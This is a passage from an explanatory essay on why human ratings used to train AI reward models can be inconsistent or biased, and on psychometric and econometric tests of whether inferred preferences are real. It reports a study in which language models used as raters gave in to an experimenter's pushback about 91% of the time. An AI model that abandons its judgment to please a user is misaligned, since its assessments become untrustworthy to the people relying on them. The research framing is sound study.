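In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be clearly worse. In about 8% of the paired scores, raters ranked the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. A slip with the slider would explain those two scores at least as well as the rater having no opinion.

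### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would use. They took samples of five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In the main text, they report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In an appendix, they report that verdicts changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent raters scored requests about 13 points higher on average.

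"Inconsistent" has a special meaning in this test. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores.

Two people might score ten requests about privacy, five of them dangerous and five innocent. One gives all ten a score of 80. The other gives the dangerous ones 90 and the innocent ones 10. By this measure the first person is perfectly consistent, and the second may look no better than random despite judging every request on its merits. So the stricter raters may have firmer values, or they may just be reacting to the topic.

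The changed verdicts therefore show that two groups of raters disagree, but not that the group with the lower ratio is right. Some verdicts would also change if a developer dropped half the raters at random, particularly on requests that score close to 50. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so their study doesn't show whether filtering would improve one.

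A perfectly consistent rater may still not be measuring what the developer had in mind. The paper points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater's scores could stay the same every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal that the two interpret the word differently.

### Defending an answer they didn't choose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested raters with a trick psychologists first used on people choosing between photographs of faces. The 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why they had picked it. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

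Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

Participants who didn't report a swap may never have had a preference, or they may have forgotten which answer they preferred. A diner may like one of two similar soups better and still not notice when the waiter brings the other. To catch a swap, participants had to remember the text they had chosen, recognize that the text on the page was different, and be willing to say so. The page showed only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with. Some may have noticed the swap but said nothing because they blamed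 a glitch or wanted to finish and get paid.

Participants' written explanations suggest that some preferences did exist. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the answer the person had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen, which is hard to explain if people had been choosing at random. One participant, for example, praised details about Columbus that appeared only in the original choice. The reasons fitted the substitute in another 21% of swaps and were too vague to classify in 35.5%. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking.

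The 21% who could defend either answer are more troubling, because their stated reasons are weak evidence of why they chose as they did. But a person can have a preference without knowing the reasons for it. A researcher could test for such a preference by showing people the same two answers a week later and checking whether they make the same choice. Wu lists repeated testing as future work.

The 91% also doesn't measure errors in real training data, because the participants made their choices before the swap and a developer would normally record the original choice. Their agreement with the dataset's existing labels may be more relevant. It was only 56%, when coin flips would have agreed half the time. The participants could have had firm preferences that differed from those of the original raters, but agreement would also be low if many of the pairs were too close to call.

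Telling people what they chose can change what they choose later. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to favor it afterwards, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Asking people about a choice may therefore change the preference the researcher hoped to measure.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

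Over the many thousands of comparisons a reward model learns from, these errors cancel if people without a view choose at random. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters have a view, and 54 of those prefer answer A to answer B. If the other 40 choose at random, A wins by about 74 to 26. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the random choices shrink the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.2 points to about 1, but A still scores higher.

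Wu's experiments with reward models support this. Wu took a public set of 160,800 comparisons, reversed some of the labels at random and trained models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu considers this dangerous because a developer who checks accuracy would hardly notice the bad labels. Such small drops are also to be expected. If three quarters of raters prefer an answer and someone reverses 30% of all the votes at random, 60% of the votes still favor that answer. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink. In the smaller model, the average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong.

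Averaging ratings doesn't cancel errors that lean in one direction. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B. Fifty have no view and all pick B because it is longer. Of the 50 with a view, 45 prefer A. B wins 55 to 45, and adding more raters of the same kind would only make the wrong result more certain.

PluriHarms contains an example of each situation. For the two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but individual differences canceled almost exactly, leaving average scores of 48 and 49. The two reactor requests had average scores of 80 and 65. If those requests are equivalent, a developer who averaged the scores would still get a measure of harm that depended on the wording.

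Statisticians can model such errors by estimating how noisy each rater is, giving erratic raters less weight, and adding a term for features such as length or wording. These methods are useful, but they need suitable data. If each pair of answers gets one rating from one person, as in the standard procedure that Wu describes, it is hard to tell a firm preference from a random choice. Repeating some of the questions would help.

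Repeating the ratings wouldn't reveal people's true views if their answers were biased in one direction. A statistical model could show that one wording of the reactor request adds 15 points to the harm score. But the scores alone wouldn't show whether 80 or 65 is the better estimate, or whether the raters had a settled view at all. The developer has to assume what counts as an error, just as an observer of Ruth and her lottery tickets does.

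Errors may also concentrate on the pairs that are hardest to judge. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the model ranked about 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Reversing a random 30% changed the ranking of only about 20% of test pairs. This difference probably overstates the danger, because Wu reversed every close pair, while raters with no view would get about half of them right by luck. Still, an error rate that is harmless when errors are spread evenly may not be harmless when they fall mostly on close pairs.

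The reward model's own scores do not reveal errors in its training labels. Wu had models pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on the original labels as the judge. A model trained with half its labels reversed, which makes them pure noise, picked no better than chance. Yet the more answers it had to choose from, the higher it scored its picks. Wu also reports that a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers, put the wrong answer first in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months after the release, until people found it by inspecting the data by hand.

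### Human ratings in 2026

These problems still matter because developers still use human ratings. They now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on feedback from other models, but no program can check whether a refusal was too cautious or an answer about a divorce was tactful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these newer methods may make ratings less important. But they judge, without figures from the developers, that preference data remained central in 2026 to safety training, personalization and the evaluation of finished models.

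Some methods replace many individual ratings with a short list of written principles, which a model then applies. People still have to choose the principles, and the wording may influence their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people might agree to different degrees that an AI system "should be honest" and that it "should not deceive users".

A language model can also do the rating. Wu tried the swapping trick on 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Nine almost always detected the swap when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, presumably because their earlier reply was still in the conversation. But when the experimenter disagreed with their choice and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Newer models may well give in less often. Developers also tend to judge an AI rater by how often it agrees with human raters,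 so the test depends on the quality of the human ratings. For example, an AI rater that always agreed with the person who scored one greeting 10, 50 and 100 would have to be just as inconsistent.

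## What evidence would show that a learned preference is real?

Checking an AI rater against human ratings works only if the human ratings are sound, and there is no trusted record of people's preferences to test them against. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety and intelligence, and they have proposed two main standards for deciding whether a measurement succeeds without such a record.

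### Two standards of proof

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a measurement by its place in a theory. The theory links the construct being measured to other constructs and to what people can observe, and they called these links a *nomological network*. Researchers test predictions derived from the network. A confirmed prediction supports both the measurement and the theory, while a failed one shows that at least one of them is flawed.

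If the commuter drives seven extra minutes for a river view because she loves scenery, she should also pay more for a sea view and take the shorter road in December, when she drives to work in the dark.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set a simpler and stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Confirmed predictions are evidence of validity but don't prove it, because something else may explain them. For example, wealthier commuters may live near the river road and also book rooms with sea views. A score based on their driving would then predict their hotel bookings even if a love of scenery had no effect on the score.

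By this standard, the seven-minute estimate is valid only if the commuter weighs the view against travel time and the estimate depends on how she weighs them. If she took up bird-watching and came to enjoy the river more, she should accept a longer detour, and the estimate should rise. But if she drives that way from habit, enjoying the river more would not change the estimate.

A strict behaviorist can accept much of Cronbach and Meehl's standard, because one pattern of choices can predict another, but not Borsboom's, because a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. For anyone who thinks preferences help cause choices, Borsboom's standard expresses what "real" should mean. But researchers can't observe the cause directly, so they have to rule out other causes one at a time. The tests that do this follow, roughly in order of strength.

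### Recovering preferences from simulated people

Researchers can create simulated people with known preferences, apply their method to the simulated behavior, and see whether it returns the preferences they put in. For example, an observer who assumes the wrong reward for leaving the gym will misjudge how much Nora dislikes the trip there. If he tested his method on a simulated Nora first, he would discover the error.

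He would not discover it if he built the same assumption into the simulation, because his method would recover the simulated Nora's reward perfectly and still be wrong about the real Nora. Passing this test rules out faulty software and a shortage of data, but not a mistaken behavioral model.

The test is more informative if some of the simulated people lack the preference. A researcher could simulate commuters who drive purely from habit. If the software reports that they love the river, the same report about a real commuter is weak evidence.

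### Repeating the measurement

A second travel log, from another month, can rule out chance. It would show whether a commuter was flipping a coin every morning, just as repeated questions showed which raters were inconsistent. It can't rule out habits or settled false beliefs, because either could easily produce the same choices in both months.

Predicting new behavior under familiar conditions is also a form of repetition, however much data it involves. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues trained their software on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million others from different dates within the same two weeks. The share of routes it predicted exactly was 15.9% higher than with a hand-built rule for cars, and 24.1% higher for mopeds and other two-wheelers. The paper reports these gains as a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

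The results suggest that much of the gain in predicting routes came from something other than general preferences. In nine metropolitan areas, the hand-built rule predicted 42.7% of car routes. A simple reward based on general road features, such as distance, surface and speed limit, predicted 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate value for every stretch of road raised this to 50.3%. A general preference, such as a dislike of unpaved roads, should apply to roads a driver has never seen, but a value attached to one stretch can reflect anything unusual about that place.

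A map of Nottingham wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. The navigation software compensated by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. This was useful for navigation, but drivers don't take that road because they like the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect travelers' true preferences.

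They also compared three behavioral models that make different assumptions about how drivers plan ahead. With the same kind of reward, the three models predicted between 49.9% and 50.3% of car routes in the nine areas, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer one account of drivers' planning over another.

The study shows that drivers depart from the fastest route in systematic ways that persist from day to day. Preferences presumably explain part of this, but habits, map errors and the navigation software's suggestions may also contribute.

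### Agreement between different instruments

If a score comes from the way a researcher asked or observed, a different method should not reproduce it. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. They called the resulting table a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

Suppose a researcher scores 500 commuters on how much they love scenery and dislike traffic, once from travel logs and once from a questionnaire. These invented figures show what she might find if the log scores reflected people's tastes, and what she might find if they reflected habit.

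| Correlation of scenery scores from the logs with | If tastes drive the logs | If habit drives the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery, from the logs a month later | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scenery, from the questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Dislike of traffic, from the logs | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Dislike of traffic, from the questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Repeating the measurement gives 0.90 whether taste or habit drives the scores, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but the next two rows can. If tastes drive the scores, two measures of the same taste should agree better than measures of two different tastes that share a method. If habit drives them, the pattern reverses, because someone whose old road is both pretty and quiet scores high on both love of scenery and dislike of traffic, and someone whose old road is an ugly main road scores low on both.

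Choice-task measures of risk preference do poorly both on this test and when repeated. But passing the test wouldn't prove that a preference exists. Wealth could explain why the same people take scenic drives and book sea views, and two questionnaires could agree because both record how people like to see themselves.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives a useful design for such comparisons, which was tested on AI models but would also work with people. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and repetitive work, in five question formats, five times each. Because every model faced every outcome in every format, a statistical analysis could separate preferences that were consistent across formats from those that depended on the format.

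One feature of Hung's study worth copying is its baseline from simulated data. Hung generated 200 artificial studies in which each model had a single set of preferences that determined its answers in all five formats. Because of random error, the analysis still attributed an average of 28% of the differences between models' preferences to the format. Before collecting the real data, Hung decided to treat a result within the range of these simulations as no evidence that format mattered.

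Doubling the number of repetitions in Hung's study would have raised the estimated reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would have raised it to 0.52. The new formats have to be really different, though. Two of the five that Hung used, making a choice and predicting that same choice, gave almost identical rankings, so they were effectively one format.

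### Prediction in a changed environment

The commuter took the long road every morning from April to October, so a model that only imitates her predicts that she will take it in December too. A model that infers she loves the view predicts that she will switch to the shorter road once it is too dark to see the river. Someone who drives by habit, or who has never heard of the shorter road, would keep taking the long one. If she switches, habit and ignorance become much less likely explanations. Behavior in two sufficiently different environments can even determine the whole reward function up to a constant, provided the behavioral model is right.

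*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for predicting the sure amount that people would consider as good as a given lottery. The methods include prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method with no theory of preferences. When both were tested on the same group of people they had been fitted to, the random forest predicted slightly better for most groups.

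The economists then tested each method on a new group and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that group directly. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of ratios, the range was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Prospect theory was therefore much less likely to perform badly on a new group.

Prospect theory's advantage disappeared when the new group faced the same lotteries as the old one. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes that economic models do better precisely when the task requires extrapolation. The result supports the idea that prospect theory captures something general about how people respond to odds and prizes. It is weaker evidence about any one person's attitude to risk, because the analysis fitted models to whole groups, and the same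 person can seem cautious in one task and bold in another.

### A railway that had not opened

The economist Daniel McFadden ran one of the best-known tests of this kind in the 1970s. The San Francisco area was building a new rail system, BART, and he wanted to forecast how many people would commute on it. A model that copied commuters' existing choices couldn't do this, because nobody had taken BART yet.

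McFadden's team used existing trips to estimate how people weighed features such as cost, waiting time and walking. They then described a BART journey by the same features and applied the softmax rule. As McFadden recounts in Access Magazine (2002), they predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

But McFadden writes in Access Magazine that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, and had expected buses to carry 14.9% of trips when they carried 12.2%.

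*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) shows how large such errors could be. Kenneth Train, also at Berkeley, fitted a similar model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened and compared the model's predictions with a sample taken afterwards.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94% | 5.20% |
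| BART, reached by bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| All BART trips | 12.29% | 6.77% |

Train investigated three possible causes of the overestimate. One was the softmax rule, which can exaggerate the effect of a new option that resembles an old one. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the rule predicts that a third will choose each option, so two thirds will take a bus, although nothing important has changed. But two models that avoid this problem still overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model, so the softmax rule was probably not the main cause.

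Walking to BART also seemed to have some drawback that the model left out. Finally, some of the walking times were wrong. Planners had calculated them for a future network with many more bus lines, so the walks to bus stops looked too short. This would make the model predict too many bus riders even if its weights on time and money were correct.

A forecast can therefore fail because of wrong facts about the options as well as wrong preferences, and it can succeed because its errors cancel. McFadden's result is good evidence that the way people weigh time, money and convenience carries over, at least roughly, to a kind of transport they have never used. It doesn't confirm the weight the model gave to each feature, and it is even weaker evidence about any particular commuter's preferences. McFadden thinks that asking people to make carefully designed hypothetical choices has since greatly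 improved forecasts for new products.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

A randomized experiment is a cleaner test, because it shows what would have happened without the change. In 1997 and 1998, the Mexican program PROGRESA paid poor families in randomly selected villages to keep their children in school. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) used only data from before the program began to fit a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, an earlier version of the study, specifies that no family whose data went into the model had received a subsidy.

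Such a forecast is possible because families that sent a child to school were already giving up the wages the child could have earned. Suppose a family has 300 pesos a week and its child could earn 100. With a school subsidy of 40, the family would have 340 pesos if the child went to school and 400 if the child worked. An unsubsidized family with 340 pesos of its own and a child who could earn 60 faces the same choice. If the two families are otherwise alike, the unsubsidized family's behavior predicts what the other would do with a subsidy. Wolpin and Todd's model is more elaborate because parents in it also plan for later years.

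*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* reports that the model's predictions tracked the effects the experiment measured. This is better evidence about preferences than the Google result, because a model that merely copied the attendance of unsubsidized families would have predicted no effect. The model's success suggests that parents trade income against schooling, and that a peso of subsidy affects them much as a peso of lost wages does.

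Parents may respond to a schooling subsidy because they want their children to be educated, or because they expect, perhaps too optimistically, that a diploma will bring higher wages later. Both reasons could produce the same response, so the response doesn't show why they value schooling. An economist could forecast attendance without knowing the reason, but an adviser helping a family decide would need to know whether its expectations were accurate.

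The forecast could also have failed if accepting the money had embarrassed families. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) examines this possibility, which it calls a stigma effect. Forty pesos of subsidy would then be worth less to parents than forty pesos of wages. Families never offered a subsidy couldn't reveal this, so researchers would need data from the villages that received one.

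### Changing the behavioral model

Several models of how people choose may predict behavior equally well, so researchers should also check whether the inferred preference stays about the same under each of them. Nora's apparent dislike of the trip to the gym fails this check because it depends heavily on how patient the observer assumes she is. If an estimate is about the same under several plausible models, it doesn't result from choosing one of them over another, although it might still result from an error they share.

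In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people steering a figure across busy roads in a simulator and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues instead used several planners that look different distances ahead but share one reward function, plus a component that estimates how much to rely on each planner in a given situation.

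On maps kept out of training, the new model predicted a pedestrian's next action correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. On the highway, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.8%. But a program that imitated the participants, with no reward function, scored 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% on the highway. The new model's improvement over the standard method is evidence that people have limited foresight, or at least behave more like planners with limited foresight. It can't be evidence for the learned reward, since a program without one predicted better.

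The more relevant comparison is between the rewards that the standard and the new method inferred for the same person, which correlated at about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the driving game. Running the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.87, respectively, so changing the assumption about foresight made little more difference than restarting the training. The learned rewards also reflected more than how often people took each action. In all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, the reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting, although participants waited more often in six of them. This makes sense if people want to get across and wait only because a car is coming.

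The inferred rewards therefore pass this test, but the two methods are similar. Both use a version of the softmax rule, and neither allows for false beliefs about the traffic. Agreement with a more different model, such as one based on habit, would have been stronger evidence.

Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers. People whose foresight seemed to vary less between situations reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation weakened to −0.23 after the researchers accounted for how well people did in the task, and could then be due to chance.

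A recovery test used simulated pedestrians whose foresight did not depend on the situation. The method's estimates of their foresight still varied more than half as much as they did for simulated pedestrians whose foresight really varied. Data from the first group also reproduced most of the correlation with anxiety, at −0.24. So the correlation may reflect how far ahead anxious people generally look, rather than how they adjust to danger.

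The method did better on another measure, which was how much simulated pedestrians' foresight changed near a vehicle. The true and recovered rankings correlated at 0.90. In the driving game, the corresponding measure correlated at 0.42 with people's self-reported tendency to act without thinking, after the researchers accounted for task scores. But separate training runs ranked the drivers quite differently on this measure, with correlations of only about 0.2 between runs.

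Even a strong correlation would have validated only the planner, not the preferences. Two people can want equally badly to cross a road even if one plans two steps ahead and the other plans ten. The recovery test also covered only the component that chooses between planners, so it doesn't show that the method can recover a known reward. A better planner should help researchers infer rewards more accurately, but this is only indirect support for the inferred preferences.

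### Asking the person

A preference can pass all these tests and still rest on a mistake. The commuter may switch to the shorter road in December because she believes the river road is icy, when the council salts it every night. Researchers could correct her belief and see whether she goes back. Informed endorsement extends this test: researchers tell her the relevant facts, show her what they inferred about her, ask whether it is right, and watch whether she acts accordingly.

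Checking whether a person keeps making a choice after she learns the relevant facts and reflects on it can exclude explanations such as ignorance, false beliefs and habits that she would drop if she noticed them. Suppose Ruth buys a lottery ticket every Saturday. If she learns the odds, keeps buying and explains that she enjoys a week of daydreaming, it becomes much less plausible that she buys because she overestimates her chances.

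One objection is that her answer is also behavior that needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to what people say as well as what they buy. There are also ordinary reasons to doubt what people say. Participants in Wu's experiment, for example, defended chatbot answers they had rejected minutes earlier.

The objection is right that endorsement still requires assumptions about people, but so does all other evidence. Endorsement is useful alongside behavior because the two tend to mislead for different reasons. For example, habit can distort a commuter's travel log, while politeness can distort their answers in an interview. Suppose that, among commuters who don't care about scenery, habit makes 30% look as if they do, and politeness makes 20% agree when a researcher suggests that they do. If the two errors are unrelated, both will mislead the researcher about only 6%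 of these commuters.

The errors may well be related, especially if the researcher tells people the answer before asking them to confirm it. A fairer test would show each commuter four profiles, one based on her own trips and three on other people's, and ask which describes her best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If commuters did much better, and made the same choice a month later, suggestion and politeness would be unlikely to explain it. They might still be recognizing their habits rather than their tastes, so the profiles should describe what people would do in situations they haven't yet faced.

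Endorsement also bears on whether an assistant should satisfy a preference, which the other tests don't address. Adam's compulsion to buy kitchenware exists and causes his purchases, so a measure of it could meet Borsboom's standard and might predict what he would buy at new prices. If he rejects the compulsion on reflection, it is no less real, but an assistant acting on his behalf has a good reason not to satisfy it. A manager might sincerely deny favoring tall candidates even though every other test showed that he did. Someone forecasting his choices should trust those tests, and an assistant helping him hire should tell him the results.
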